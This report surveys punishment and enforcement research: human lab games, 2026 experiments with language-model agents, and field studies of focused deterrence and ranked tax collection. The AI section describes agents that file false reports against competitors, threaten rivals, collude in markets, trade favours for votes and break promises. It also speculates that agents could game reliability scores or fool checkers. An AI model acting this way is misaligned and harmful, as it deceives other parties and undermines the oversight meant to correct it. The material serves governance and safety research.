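In the experiment, 192 people played 20 rounds, in new groups of four each round. The table shows averages for those who first played ten rounds without punishment and then switched to one of three systems. Where groups could choose to hire the enforcer, the figures include groups that did not.

| System | Tokens contributed (of 5) | Earnings per person |
|---|---|---|
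| No punishment | 1.56 | $23.82 |
| Enforcer imposed | 4.57 | $37.28 |
| Option to hire the enforcer | 4.16 | $35.44 |
| Peer punishment | 4.11 | $30.69 |

Peer punishment produced almost the same contributions as the option to hire an enforcer, but it cost $5.86 per person per round, compared with $1.35 for the enforcer. A conduct-based rule that penalises one player just enough can therefore replace a lot of angrier, less accurate punishment. The enforcer's advantage shrank in the last five rounds, as players under peer punishment learned to cooperate.

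Players also seemed glad to give up taking revenge themselves. After ten rounds of peer punishment, groups hired the enforcer 72 per cent of the time when offered it. Players could still punish each other, but this cost only $0.63 per person in groups with the enforcer, compared with $4.74 for players who did not have the option to hire one. Average earnings were about 40 per cent higher with the option than without it. In the version that started without punishment, the advantage over peer punishment was only about 15 per cent. Andreoni and Gee could not explain why peer punishment did so much worse in one version than in the other. The size of the gain is also uncertain because most treatments had three sessions.

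Paying for the enforcer creates a second-order problem, since members can leave the payment to others, but it hardly mattered here. The group had to raise only $2 in total to hire an enforcer that could in theory increase each member's earnings by about $25, and groups usually paid more than they needed to. In a harder case, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski found in 2012 that most participants preferred a paid central punisher to peer punishment when the punisher also penalised people who contributed to the project but not to enforcement.

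People may be reluctant to create a central enforcer that covers only some of them. In a 2009 experiment by Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, as Faillo and colleagues summarise it, sanctioning institutions had a reasonable chance of forming only if every player joined. Each player gained most by staying out while the others formed an institution, but the others tended to refuse to form one without that player. Such refusals could push a leading actor to join a regime that it needs, or they could leave everyone without one.

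The enforcer in Andreoni and Gee's experiment was a computer program that always followed its rule. It could not take a bribe, dislike a player or free ride on the project. Andreoni and Gee warn that a person in the same position might abuse the power, and they suggest further research on this.

### Punishers who profit

Xiao (2013), in *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience*, studied how punishment works when enforcers can profit from it. People usually take a punishment as a sign that the target has broken a norm. When they know that the punisher can profit, they no longer draw that conclusion, and in Xiao's experiment punishment then influenced behaviour much less.

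A fine makes a violation more expensive, and it also shows observers what the rule prohibits. Apart from any change in deterrence, an enforcer with a financial interest can lose some of this second effect, even when it is honest and the sanction is accurate. If a dominant shipping line fines a competitor for overloading its ships and keeps the money, other lines may conclude only that it wanted the money, even if the competitor was guilty.

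People are often right to suspect enforcers who profit from punishing. In *Justification and Legitimate Punishment*, Xiao and Tan used a game in which one player sends another a message that may be a lie, and a third party who sees whether it is can punish the sender. Most third parties who could profit from punishing did so whether or not the sender had lied, so lying added almost nothing to the sender's risk of punishment. They did this less when they had to explain their decisions. Regulators could therefore require enforcers to give reasons, a mild remedy they could adopt even where every available enforcer has some stake in the outcome.

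Fehr and Rockenbach found a related effect in 2003, in a game where one player entrusts money to another and may threaten a fine if too little comes back. Threats that seemed greedy removed most of the other player's willingness to return money, but threats that seemed fair did not. The fines were modest, so players could afford to act on their resentment. A sanction large enough to threaten a company's survival might make it comply even if the sanction looked greedy. But the sanction would have to be large enough to make up for the lost goodwill, and inspectors would have to detect violations that people might otherwise have avoided voluntarily.

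### When the punisher is also a member

In most of these games, all players have equal power to punish. In a 2010 experiment, Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace made some players' punishment more effective than others'. Groups with unequal power cooperated about as well as groups with equal power, provided punishment was equally effective on average. The stronger players punished more and earned more, but they contributed about as much as the weaker ones, so inequality alone did not lead them to exempt themselves. They still faced punishment from the others, although each punishment point from a weaker player reduced their earnings by less.

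In *Abuse of power*, Hoeft and Mill (2024) randomly chose one member of each group of four to be its only punisher for all 30 rounds. The other three could not punish the punisher, replace it or leave. Every member, including the punisher, had 20 tokens a round, and each token put into the shared project paid 0.5 tokens to every member. Punishing was free, and Hoeft and Mill did not tell the punishers what to enforce.

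They counted it as an abuse of power when a punisher penalised someone who had contributed more than the punisher had. More than 80 per cent of punishers did this at least once. That threshold is easy to meet, since each punisher had 90 chances over the 30 rounds, and some may have been only slightly less generous than their targets. Still, all of these punishments would have been forbidden under Faillo and colleagues' rule. Nor could the punishers defend them by claiming a different moral standard, because people in the same role in a related study said that it was unacceptable to punish contributions higher than their own.

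If all four members contribute everything, each ends the round with 40 tokens. The punisher can do better by contributing nothing and forcing the others to contribute everything, which leaves the punisher with 50 tokens and the others with 30 each. The others lose 30 tokens in total, but the punisher gains only 10 of them, and the remaining 20 are wasted. The others are still better off than if nobody contributed, when each would have only 20, so they have reason to resent the punisher but not to abolish the position, as in the mild-penalty case in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's theory.

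Hoeft and Mill varied how much power the punisher had. Weaker punishers could cancel the 10-token gain from free riding but no more, while stronger punishers could reduce anyone's earnings to zero. The stronger punishers abused their power more as the game went on. Deterrence did not require that much power, because a penalty slightly above 10 tokens would have made free riding worse than contributing. A regime that wants a restrained enforcer may therefore do better with penalties only a little larger than the gain from a violation. But penalties that small work only if the enforcer detects nearly every violation, as the punishers in this game did.

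In half the groups, everyone saw each member's contribution, including the punisher's. In the other half, ordinary members saw only the total. Showing individual contributions substantially reduced abuse by the stronger punishers but did little to restrain the weaker ones. Victims could not retaliate in either condition, so any restraint must have come from something like shame or concern for reputation. It is not clear why the weaker punishers responded so little. Part of the data had already appeared in a 2017 paper by Hoeft and Mill, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

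Rotating the role of punisher removes much of the punisher's temptation to free ride. Hoeft and Mill describe an earlier experiment by O'Gorman, Henrich and Van Vugt in which one randomly chosen member could punish in each round. A single punisher was enough to improve cooperation, even though punishing was expensive and brought no later benefit. A punisher who free rode in one round could easily become somebody else's target in the next. A safety regime could likewise rotate the chair of its inspection board, but a leading actor's technical lead or military strength would still make it hard to punish.

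Elections seem to be a weaker safeguard. Castillo and Hamman (2020) let groups choose their punishers democratically and found that the winners still contributed too little themselves. Results were better when the punisher had no stake in the project. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) compared elected with randomly chosen monitors in Uganda and concluded that both central sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation. Their monitors came from outside the group and gained nothing from its contributions, so they had no contributions of their own to withhold. Electing enforcers may make people more willing to obey them without improving the enforcers' own compliance.

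In Ethiopia, Kosfeld and Rustagi (2015) asked leaders of groups that manage common forests to act as outside punishers in a cooperation game, and compared their behaviour with the condition of their groups' forests. Forests were in better condition where leaders punished to promote equality and efficiency, and in worse condition where leaders punished people regardless of what they had contributed. Indiscriminate punishment may lead to worse forests, but badly managed forests may also produce leaders who punish indiscriminately. Still, the study covered forests that people depended on, and groups that had worked together for much longer than those formed for a laboratory experiment.

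## Experiments with AI agents under named and impersonal rules

Experimenters can replay a game thousands of times with AI agents and change only one sentence of its rules. The agents are language models that read the rules and history of a game as text and reply with a move. Several studies from 2026 used them to test who is punished under different rules, and whether agents use enforcement against their competitors.

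### Rules that choose a victim by wealth

Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, had three agents raise a shared fund. The agents start with a total of 12 units, divided in one of 19 ways, and have three rounds to reach a target of 1 to 12 units. This gives 228 combinations of wealth division and target. If the fund is short after a round, a rule determines which agent is eliminated, and that agent forfeits its remaining units. If the fund is still short at the end, all remaining agents are eliminated.

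Chen compared five rules. One eliminated nobody until the end. The other four eliminated one agent after each failed round: a random agent, the agent with the most votes against it, the poorest agent, or the richest agent. The rest of the instructions stayed the same. The table shows the average percentage of agents eliminated in 33,924 games with seven models.

| Model | Nobody until the end | Random agent | Agent voted out | Poorest agent | Richest agent |
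|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

The random draw is the most impersonal of the four rules that pick one victim, because every agent faces the same chance of elimination regardless of wealth. It eliminated fewer agents than the poorest-agent rule with all seven models, and fewer than the richest-agent rule with five of them. The threat to eliminate everyone at the end worked perfectly with five models but often failed with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

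Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. If the rule eliminates the poorest and nobody contributes in the first round, the agent with 1 unit drops out. The other two still have 11 units between them and can reach the target later, so they lose nothing by waiting. If the rule eliminates the richest instead, the other two have only 6 units between them and cannot reach the target, so all three agents are lost.

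The poorest-agent rule was never clearly the safest for any model in any of the 228 combinations. It eliminated a poorest agent in 30 to 87 per cent of games, depending on the model. The richest-agent rule gave more varied results. It was the safest of the five rules with Gemini 3 Pro but the least safe with four other models. In principle, it protects everyone when the richest agent can cover the whole target alone, because that agent can remove the danger by paying. But agents often gave just enough to stop being the richest, and the fund fell short.

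Eliminating the richest agent also destroys wealth that the group needs. With GPT-4.1 mini, the survivors could still cover the shortfall in 33 per cent of games after losing the richest agent, compared with 96 per cent after losing the poorest. A safety regime that expelled its leading actor might likewise lose money and expertise that it could not replace.

Voting let the agents apply the penalty to anyone they chose, and GPT-5.1 did worst under this rule. In its failed games, first-round contributions averaged 5 per cent of the target because agents kept their wealth to bargain with. They then voted out rich and poor agents alike.

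### What naming the victim changes

Chen also tested instructions that left out the sentence identifying the victim. The game still eliminated the poorest agent if the fund was short, but the agents no longer knew this in advance. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, covering 17 combinations of wealth and target, the poorest agent was eliminated 81 per cent of the time with the sentence and 22 per cent without it. Removing the sentence raised average contributions from 29 to 129 per cent of the target.

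Chen concludes that naming causes the targeting, since the payoffs were identical. But the agents' information differed, so ordinary deterrence could explain much of the effect. With the sentence, two of the three agents know they are safe as long as they stay richer than the third. They face no penalty for withholding, and contributing could even drop them into last place. The poorest agent often cannot reach the target alone, so contributing would not protect it either. The threat of a penalty therefore gives no agent a reason to contribute. Without the sentence, any agent might be penalized, so all three have a reason to contribute.

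Hiding the target was much less effective when the game was repeated. Over three rounds, the poorest agent was eliminated in 87 per cent of games when the rule named it and in 65 per cent when it did not. After the first failure, the agents could see who had been eliminated, and they inferred the hidden target in about two-thirds of the explanations they wrote from then on. Under the richest-agent rule, hiding the target raised the share of agents eliminated by 29 percentage points, because the richest agent no longer knew to step in.

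The agents had instructions to survive and become the richest, which may have encouraged them to sacrifice one another. Replacing this goal with a cooperative one lowered the elimination rate under the named rule from 87 to 68 per cent, so the competitive wording explains only part of the result.

None of Chen's rules depends on how an agent behaves, so an agent that contributed everything could be eliminated for being poor while one that contributed nothing survived. The experiment compares targeting by wealth with a lottery and with collective punishment. It does not test the kind of rule a safety regime would be most likely to use, such as penalising whichever agent contributed the smallest share of its wealth.

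### Published penalties for conduct

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested penalties that depend on conduct. In each round, two firms, each run by a language model, decide how much of each of two products to make. Prices fall as output rises, so the firms can earn more if each makes one product and leaves the other to its competitor. In earlier experiments, language models came to divide the products this way without being told to collude or being able to communicate.

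The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their instructions included a written ban on collusion and on dividing the market, and a warning that somebody might be monitoring them. In the third, a computer program watched the market and applied a published schedule of penalties.

The schedule starts with a warning, moves to fines of 35, 75 and then 100 per cent of a round's profit, and ends with a temporary suspension from the market. A firm can return to good standing by spreading its production across both products for several rounds. Every round, each firm saw its own status, its competitor's status, the kinds of behaviour the program was monitoring and how to recover.

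| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Average collusion score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Published penalties | 5.6% | 1.82 |

The written ban had no consistent effect. Two copies of Grok-4 Fast colluded less under it, but two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more. The penalties reduced the average score in all six pairings of models, including pairs from different companies.

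The program targeted firms for their conduct under a published norm and had no stake in the market. It had to punish firms often to be effective. Over the 90 runs, it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times, and only nine runs passed without any enforcement. These firms seem to have needed to be penalized before the threat deterred them, whereas in Kleiman and Kilmer's theory a sufficiently credible threat rarely has to be carried out.

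The size of the benefit is uncertain because the program penalised specialisation by each firm and concentration in each product, which the researchers also used to measure collusion. A firm could improve its score by spreading its output, whether or not customers got a better deal. Total profits fell by 16 per cent, but some of that fall came from the fines. The notices also differed. Firms under the written ban saw the same text every round, while those under the penalty schedule saw their current status and specific advice to spread their production. Testing the updated notices without fines would show how much the penalties contributed.

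False sanctions are another gap. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state that deterrence works if the expected penalty at least equals the gain from colluding, but their condition leaves out penalties on firms that comply. A firm might specialise only because it can make one product more cheaply, and the program could mistake this for collusion, so the researchers set its thresholds high to make such mistakes less likely.

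The researchers also did not test sanctions aimed at a rival. Both firms faced the same penalty schedule, so the experiment only supports impersonal penalties over no penalties. The researchers could add a version in which the program fines one named firm whatever it does, or lets one firm set the other's fines. According to deterrence theory, the named firm would then have no reason to stop colluding.

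### Competitors that make false accusations

The program in that experiment could see the whole market, but a regime that can't see everything may have to rely on its members to report one another, as in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026). The paper uses three simulated settings. Marketing agents compete for votes from simulated social media users, chatbot agents compete to give the answer users prefer, and fishing agents share a lake whose stock can collapse. Each setting has published norms adapted from real policies, such as a ban on deceptive product claims.

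In the simplest version, any report immediately removes the accused agent, which earns nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds. Half the agents were bad actors. Ye and Steinhardt created one type by training a model on bad advice and insecure code. The training was unrelated to the simulations, and nobody told these agents to abuse the reporting system.

The bad agents did so anyway in the marketing and chatbot settings, where they broke the norms more often than the good agents and filed many false reports. The system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting an agent because it sold a competing product. A few also threatened competitors or tried to recruit other agents to report them.

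In the fishing setting, the same type of agent mostly reported real violators. Ye and Steinhardt suggest the difference is strategic, because a marketing agent can win more votes by removing any competitor, whether or not that competitor follows the rules. In the lake, an agent that overfishes reduces everyone's future catch, so agents gain most by removing violators. This fits the extension of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, in which members have no reason to punish those whose compliance benefits them, but competitors do.

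The difference disappeared with a second type of bad actor, instructed to win at all costs. These agents filed false reports even in the fishing setting, where the system had removed most of the agents within three rounds.

### Making false reports expensive

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways to make the reporting system more robust. The first has a small language model check each accusation against the norms before removing anyone, but a false accuser loses nothing and can try again in the next round. The second removes the accuser if the check fails, but this also removes honest agents that make a mistake.

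The third gives each agent a reliability score based on its past reports:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

where v is the number of its reports that the checker upheld and f is the number it rejected. A new agent starts at two-thirds. Each report adds the accuser's reliability to a suspicion score for the accused, and the checker investigates when that score reaches two-thirds. A new agent can therefore trigger an investigation alone. After one false report, its reliability falls to 0.50, and it needs support from another report.

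An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true and false reports. Two accurate reports for every false one are enough to keep its reliability at two-thirds. The fourth system makes this harder with escalating penalties. The first false report counts as three, the second as six, the third as nine, and so on. One false report lowers a new agent's reliability to 0.33, and three lower it to 0.10. An agent that files ten false reports needs 330 accurate ones, instead of 20, to keep a reliability of two-thirds.

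The table shows how well each system distinguished violators from compliant agents when the bad actors were of the first type. A score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random. A score of 2 means the system removed about twice as large a share of violators as of compliant agents.

| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
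| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check first and remove false accusers | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The best system wrongly removed half as many compliant agents as the simplest one while catching the same share of violators. The version with escalating penalties ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad actor. Removing false accusers worked best when the bad actors had explicit instructions to abuse the system. Under those instructions, it scored 6.83 in the chatbot setting, compared with 1.83 for escalating penalties. But it did worse than random removal when false reports were less blatant, so it is a risky choice for a regulator that does not know what kind of abuse to expect.

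Some of the removals that counted as wrongful may have been justified. Ye and Steinhardt used a language model to decide which agents had broken the norms, and compared its verdicts with those of a more expensive AI judge that read the full records. The second judge found violations by 13 per cent of the agents that the first had cleared in the marketing setting, 28 per cent in the chatbot setting and 37 per cent in the fishing setting.

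The scores also don't show whether the threat of removal made agents behave better. They measure only which agents each system removed, which in Kleiman's terms is evidence about incapacitation rather than deterrence. The checker had no stake in the outcome, and no agent had authority over it. A leading actor that controlled the checker could make false accusations succeed however low its reliability score fell.

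### Peer punishment and rules that agents write themselves

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) reran the public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues had used with students, but with six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. The option to punish raised final contributions by about 12 tokens in the human results Teo used for comparison, but lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens among the AI agents. Three of the six sizes punished high contributors more than low ones, while the largest did the opposite. Revenge does not explain this antisocial punishment, since being punished had almost no effect on how much an agent punished in the next round. Whom the agents punished also changed with the wording of the instructions, so those results are less reliable than the finding that punishment failed to raise contributions.

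Agents may also be reluctant to create this kind of punishment. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let groups of six agents propose rules and vote on them. In 30 runs across three games, no group proposed that members pay to punish one another. A separate computer search that tested many possible rules before the game did find such a rule. Under the search's rules for the public goods game, agents were to contribute all their tokens and pay to punish anyone who gave less. These rules scored 0.47 on a combined measure of productivity, survival and lack of harm, compared with 0.38 for rules that agents had written.

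Niranjani and colleagues argue that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. Their examples suggest a narrower conclusion, because agents wrote one rule that imposed an impersonal fine, a 5 per cent penalty for contributing less than a threshold. The fine would have no effect, though, unless somebody collected it. Only ten of the 30 runs used the public goods game, so the other 20 gave agents less reason to think of this kind of punishment.

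The rules from the search did badly when the researchers changed the game so that each contributed token returned only 0.75 tokens to the group, which made contributing wasteful. These fixed rules still forced everyone to contribute and scored 0.48, while groups that wrote their own rules scored 0.54. Effective enforcement therefore made an outdated rule more harmful, which supports the advice of Schuett and colleagues to be cautious about specific rules while a technology is poorly understood.

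### Agents that hold the power to punish

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of five agents in which one, the manager, can punish and reward the others. Every agent receives 20 tokens a round, and each token contributed returns 0.32 tokens to every member. The manager sees what each agent contributed, but the others see only the total. Each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and another 10 on rewards, and each token spent lowers or raises the target's earnings by 3. In most versions, the group elects a manager every five rounds.

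The researchers report that Grok 3 contributed something in only 16 per cent of cases without a manager but in every case with one. Most of this improvement may have come from communication, because only the groups with a manager could talk. In a separate test, Grok agents that could talk but had no manager contributed 95 per cent of the time. Qwen Plus contributed 62 per cent of the time when it could talk without a manager, and between 56 and 76 per cent with one. Enforcement seems to have added little for either model.

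Elections rarely removed a manager. Single-model groups re-elected the incumbent in all 27 of their elections, and mixed groups replaced the manager in 4 of 48. Incumbents could win without a majority because the opposition split its votes among several challengers. A regime that relies on elections to restrain its enforcer might need a run-off vote or term limits.

Paying the manager a salary of 5 tokens a round led more agents to trade favours for votes. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen offered private deals when there was no salary. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Grok began to do so once there was one, and only GPT-4o never did. Agents honoured 18 per cent of the deals that the researchers could trace from vote to reward. In a safety regime, an enforcer could protect its position by promising members lenient treatment.

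Seyedin and colleagues also varied the information agents received about punishments. In the open version, every agent was told whom the manager had punished, by how much and why. In the anonymous version, the target was told only that it had lost tokens. Broken promises about contributions rose from zero in the open version to 2.0 per cent in the anonymous version for Claude, 2.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 4.3 per cent for Grok, but stayed at about 21 per cent for Qwen.

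These differences are small, and the researchers ran only a few games per condition without estimating the uncertainty. Their results also varied widely under apparently identical conditions. Without a manager or communication, Gemini contributed 96 per cent of the time in one set of games and 55.5 per cent in another. The main text reports visibility results for six models, but the appendix lists only four in that test.

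Seyedin and colleagues counted broken promises but did not examine whether managers punished the right agents. In Hoeft and Mill's experiment with people, powerful punishers abused their power less when individual contributions were visible. Seyedin and colleagues did not establish whether openness has the same effect on AI managers. Their cooperation figures also combine managers with workers, so they do not show whether managers contributed less than the agents they could punish. In six further pairings, a manager from one model oversaw workers from another, but the managers punished nobody.

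### How far the results apply to newer models

By December 2026, the models in these experiments were weaker than the best available, and several were already old when the researchers tested them. More capable models might understand the rules better and cooperate more, or they might be better at exploiting the rules.

Chen's results give some reason to expect exploitation. Under the rule that named the poorest agent, each company's newer or larger models eliminated a poorest agent more often than its older or smaller ones. The rate was 30 per cent of games for GPT-4.1 nano, 38 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini and 86 per cent for GPT-5.1. It rose from 41 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 63 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 59 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 87 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. But these are only seven models, and they differ in training as well as in age and size.

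Teo's largest model was the one that punished low contributors instead of high ones, so greater capability does not always make targeting worse. Training may matter more. When Ye and Steinhardt increased the bad training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples, their bad actors filed more false reports. Ye and Steinhardt also found similar abuse with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, which suggests the problem is not limited to one company's system.

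Newer agents could also defeat some of the safeguards. Ye and Steinhardt's calculations assume that an agent files false reports at a steady rate. A more sophisticated agent could time its false reports by watching its reliability score, or several agents could accuse the same competitor together. Agents might also learn to write accusations that fool the checker, which was a very small model in these experiments.

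The incentives behind the results seem more likely to carry over than the exact rates. An agent that gains customers whenever a competitor disappears has a reason to make false accusations, whatever model it runs on. The safest rule, by contrast, differed between models even within Chen's simple game. Chen therefore recommends repeating the tests whenever the model, its instructions, the agents' resources or the rule changes. In a system shared by several companies, an update to one company's agents could require retesting everyone's.

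## Field evidence from policing, tax collection, shipping and aviation

Police forces, tax offices and port inspectors first have to convince people that a threat is real, whereas players in a laboratory know that the punisher can act. These agencies usually lack the staff to carry out the threat against everyone, so many concentrate on a few named actors.

### Boston's promise to named gangs

Homicides of people aged 24 and under in Boston rose from 22 in 1987 to 73 in 1990, then averaged 44 a year from 1991 to 1995. *Reducing Gun Violence* (Kennedy, Braga and colleagues, 2001) describes how a group of police, probation officers, prosecutors, social workers and Harvard researchers looked for a way to reduce these killings. The group traced much of the killing to about 1,300 chronic offenders in 61 gangs, who mostly hurt one another in feuds.

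The group took its method from what the gang police had already done on Wendover Street. For three months, officers had enforced every law they could against a single gang. They served old warrants, took away unregistered cars, shut down drug sales and arrested people for drinking in public. They also told the gang's members that they had come because of the shooting and would leave when it stopped. Members eventually walked into the unit's headquarters with paper bags full of guns. The officers left, and warned that they would return if the violence resumed.

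Operation Ceasefire made this the city's standard response in 1996. Its first real test came with the Vamp Hill Kings, a gang whose members were killing each other. Police cut the gang's street drug trade by nearly 80 per cent, and federal prosecutors took over the case of a member caught with a pistol. On 15 May, officials brought about a dozen of the Kings to a courthouse and explained what had happened to them and why. At such meetings, officials told gangs, "This is a promise, not a deal." A gang that stopped shooting would escape the extra attention, but officers would still arrest its members for selling drugs.

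Boston's officials targeted gangs based on their conduct. Suppose ordinary policing takes 20 units a month from a gang whether or not it shoots anyone, and a crackdown takes 50. The difference of 30 is the deterrence margin, and it disappears if the crackdown continues after the shooting stops. The officials therefore had to both start and end crackdowns when they said they would.

The promise was more impersonal for gangs than for their individual members. If one member fired a gun, every member suffered, including anyone who had tried to prevent it. The designers wanted this because they hoped members would restrain one another. A regulator does something similar when it fines a company for one employee's decision. The method makes sense only where the group can control its members.

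As a harsher option, Boston officials could also dismantle a gang permanently. They used a federal drug investigation to do this to the Intervale Posse, which they considered perhaps the worst gang in the city and whose leader had ignored repeated warnings. Kennedy and colleagues describe this as the top of a four-level scale, reserved for violent groups that officials judged beyond saving. In Kleiman's terms it was incapacitation. It may have made later warnings to other gangs more believable, but once the investigation had begun, it gave the Intervale Posse no reason to behave better.

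The group thought it could run only three or four intensive operations at once, fewer than the number of active feuds. It planned to calm two warring gangs, warn their other enemies that an attack on either would bring the same treatment, and work across the city this way. The plan closely resembles Kleiman's dynamic concentration, but the group didn't need it. After a second big crackdown in August 1996, warnings were enough for roughly a year, until a new gang called the Buckshot Crew ignored one and officers arrested its members on drug charges. Members of other gangs had reported the Buckshot Crew to officials, complaining that it would "ruin it for everybody". They gained from reporting a real violator, as did the agents that shared a lake in Ye and Steinhardt's simulation.

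Youth homicides fell to 26 in 1996 and 15 in 1997. After allowing for trends and seasons, Kennedy and colleagues estimated a 63 per cent fall in the monthly number, along with a 25 per cent fall in gun assaults. The drop in homicides was larger and more sudden than in most other American cities they examined. But Ceasefire aimed at every gang in Boston, which left none for comparison. Officials were also pursuing gun traffickers and offering gang members help at the time. Kennedy and colleagues accept that the cause of the fall can't be known for certain. When Boston later revived the programme, shootings involving the targeted gangs fell by 31 per cent relative to those involving similar gangs that officials had not targeted. This is better evidence. The fall is about half the original 63 per cent, although it measures gang shootings rather than youth homicides.

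### Smaller effects in stronger studies

Dozens of places copied Boston's approach, which criminologists call focused deterrence. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2019) pooled 24 evaluations, all but one from the United States. The table shows the average reduction in crime in standard deviations, which let researchers combine studies that use different measures. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect.

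| Evaluations | Average effect |
|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.38 |
| Compared with unlike places or groups | 0.70 |
| Compared with matched places or groups | 0.19 |
| Published in journals | 0.48 |
| Found elsewhere | 0.16 |
| Gang programmes | 0.66 |
| Programmes for high-risk individuals | 0.20 |
| Drug-market programmes | 0.09 |

Studies with matched comparisons found effects less than a third as large as the others did. Studies not published in journals also found much smaller effects than journal articles did, which suggests that disappointing results are harder to publish. When Braga and colleagues corrected statistically for missing studies, the overall average effect fell from 0.38 to 0.22.

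The large advantage of gang programmes is partly due to how they were evaluated. Nine of the 12 gang evaluations used comparison groups that differed from the treated groups, while none of the three evaluations of programmes for individuals did. Still, the three gang evaluations with matched comparisons, in Chicago, Boston and Los Angeles, found effects between 0.41 and 0.57, well above the averages for the other two types. Gangs may also be easier to deter, because a gang that stops shooting gives its enemies less reason to shoot, which makes them easier to deter in turn.

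The drug-market programmes seemed to make the most credible threat but had the smallest effect. Officials prepared a case against a nonviolent dealer, suspended it, and promised to revive it if the dealer sold drugs again. One possible reason for the small effect is that four of the nine programmes had trouble getting the local community involved, and these had almost no effect (0.05, against 0.18 for the rest). Another is that when a dealer quits, somebody else can take over the customers. A safety regime whose members compete for the same customers could have this problem too, if one developer's restraint makes carelessness more profitable for another.

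The evidence has improved since then. Braga, Turchan and Weisburd (2026), in *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, reviewed 50 evaluations, nine of them randomised trials. Crime fell by 23 per cent overall relative to the comparison groups, and by 16 per cent in the randomised trials. Gang programmes again had the largest effects. Braga helped to design Ceasefire, so these reviews are not independent, but they show clearly how the estimates shrink. An effect of 16 per cent under random assignment is hard to dismiss, though it is far smaller than the earlier figure of 63 per cent.

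It is much less clear how much the threat itself contributed. A typical programme combines warnings and crackdowns with job training, housing help and appeals from local people, and Braga and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most evaluations could not show which part mattered. They mention one trial that comes closer to isolating the message's effect. Hamilton, Rosenfeld and Levin found in 2018 that high-risk people on probation or parole who attended a notification meeting were less likely to be arrested over the next 17 months. But the meeting could have worked by frightening people, by treating them with respect, or both.

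The Youth Endowment Fund's *Focused Deterrence* describes a large English trial that randomly assigned 2,976 people in five cities. Delivery finished in March 2026, and results on offending are due in late 2027. Police ran some sites and local violence reduction units ran others. The units persuaded more people to accept support than the police did, but delivered the warnings less consistently. A difference in results between the two groups of sites would be informative, though there are only five sites and the trial did not assign leadership at random. Court delays also made the warnings harder to deliver convincingly, because a promise of swift consequences depends on every agency involved.

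The 2019 review found no significant displacement of crime into neighbouring areas, contrary to what critics of targeting often expect, and some sign that the benefits spread. This finding may not apply to industries that can relocate, because companies and capital move more easily than street gangs.

### A ranked list of tax debtors in Lima

The police targeted groups for committing violence, which everyone could recognise. A tax office in Peru tested a method closer to the priority orders of deterrence theory, in which an enforcer ranks violators and tells them their rank.

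About 30 per cent of taxpayers in Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima, fall behind on their property taxes at some point in the year. The district's last resort is garnishment, which means taking the money from a debtor's bank account. This requires lawyers and the bank's cooperation, and the district thought it could manage about 400 orders a month. *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) reports a trial run with the district in 2021, involving 13,432 taxpayers who had missed their first payment of the year.

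The district handled a randomly chosen control group as usual. It told everyone in the group that they were late, sent most of them a legal writ, waited about three months, and then garnished mainly those who owed most. Nobody in the group knew how likely they were to be garnished next.

In the other group, the district ranked taxpayers each week. It gave the top 400 a deadline, on average six weeks away, after which it would begin garnishment. It told the next 400 that they had 12 weeks but might move into the top group sooner. It told everyone else only what they owed and that they could move up later. Taxpayers who had paid more than half their debt left the ranking, and others took their places.

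The ranking used the ratio of the money the district could expect to receive to the garnishment capacity it could expect to use. If q is the chance that a taxpayer cannot pay and D is the debt, the score is

(1 − q) × D / q

A debtor who owes 1,000 and has a 20 per cent chance of being unable to pay scores 4,000, while one who owes 2,000 and has a 50 per cent chance scores 2,000. The one who owes less comes first because a threat alone will probably get them to pay, without using up a garnishment.

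The district garnished about as many taxpayers in the ranked group (533) as in the control group (531). Over five months it collected 9.2 per cent more from the ranked group, or 7.5 per cent more after Kapon and colleagues corrected for the influence of a few large payments. It also sent the ranked group about a third as many notices and writs as the control group. The gain came from using the same capacity differently, as the theory predicts, but it was modest compared with the theory's prediction that almost everybody who can pay will do so.

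One reason is that taxpayers in Lima delayed paying, which kept their places from going to the next person. In theory, a taxpayer who faces certain garnishment pays at once and frees the place. Kapon and colleagues conclude that an enforcer may do better to threaten somewhat more people than it can punish, which the simple theory rules out.

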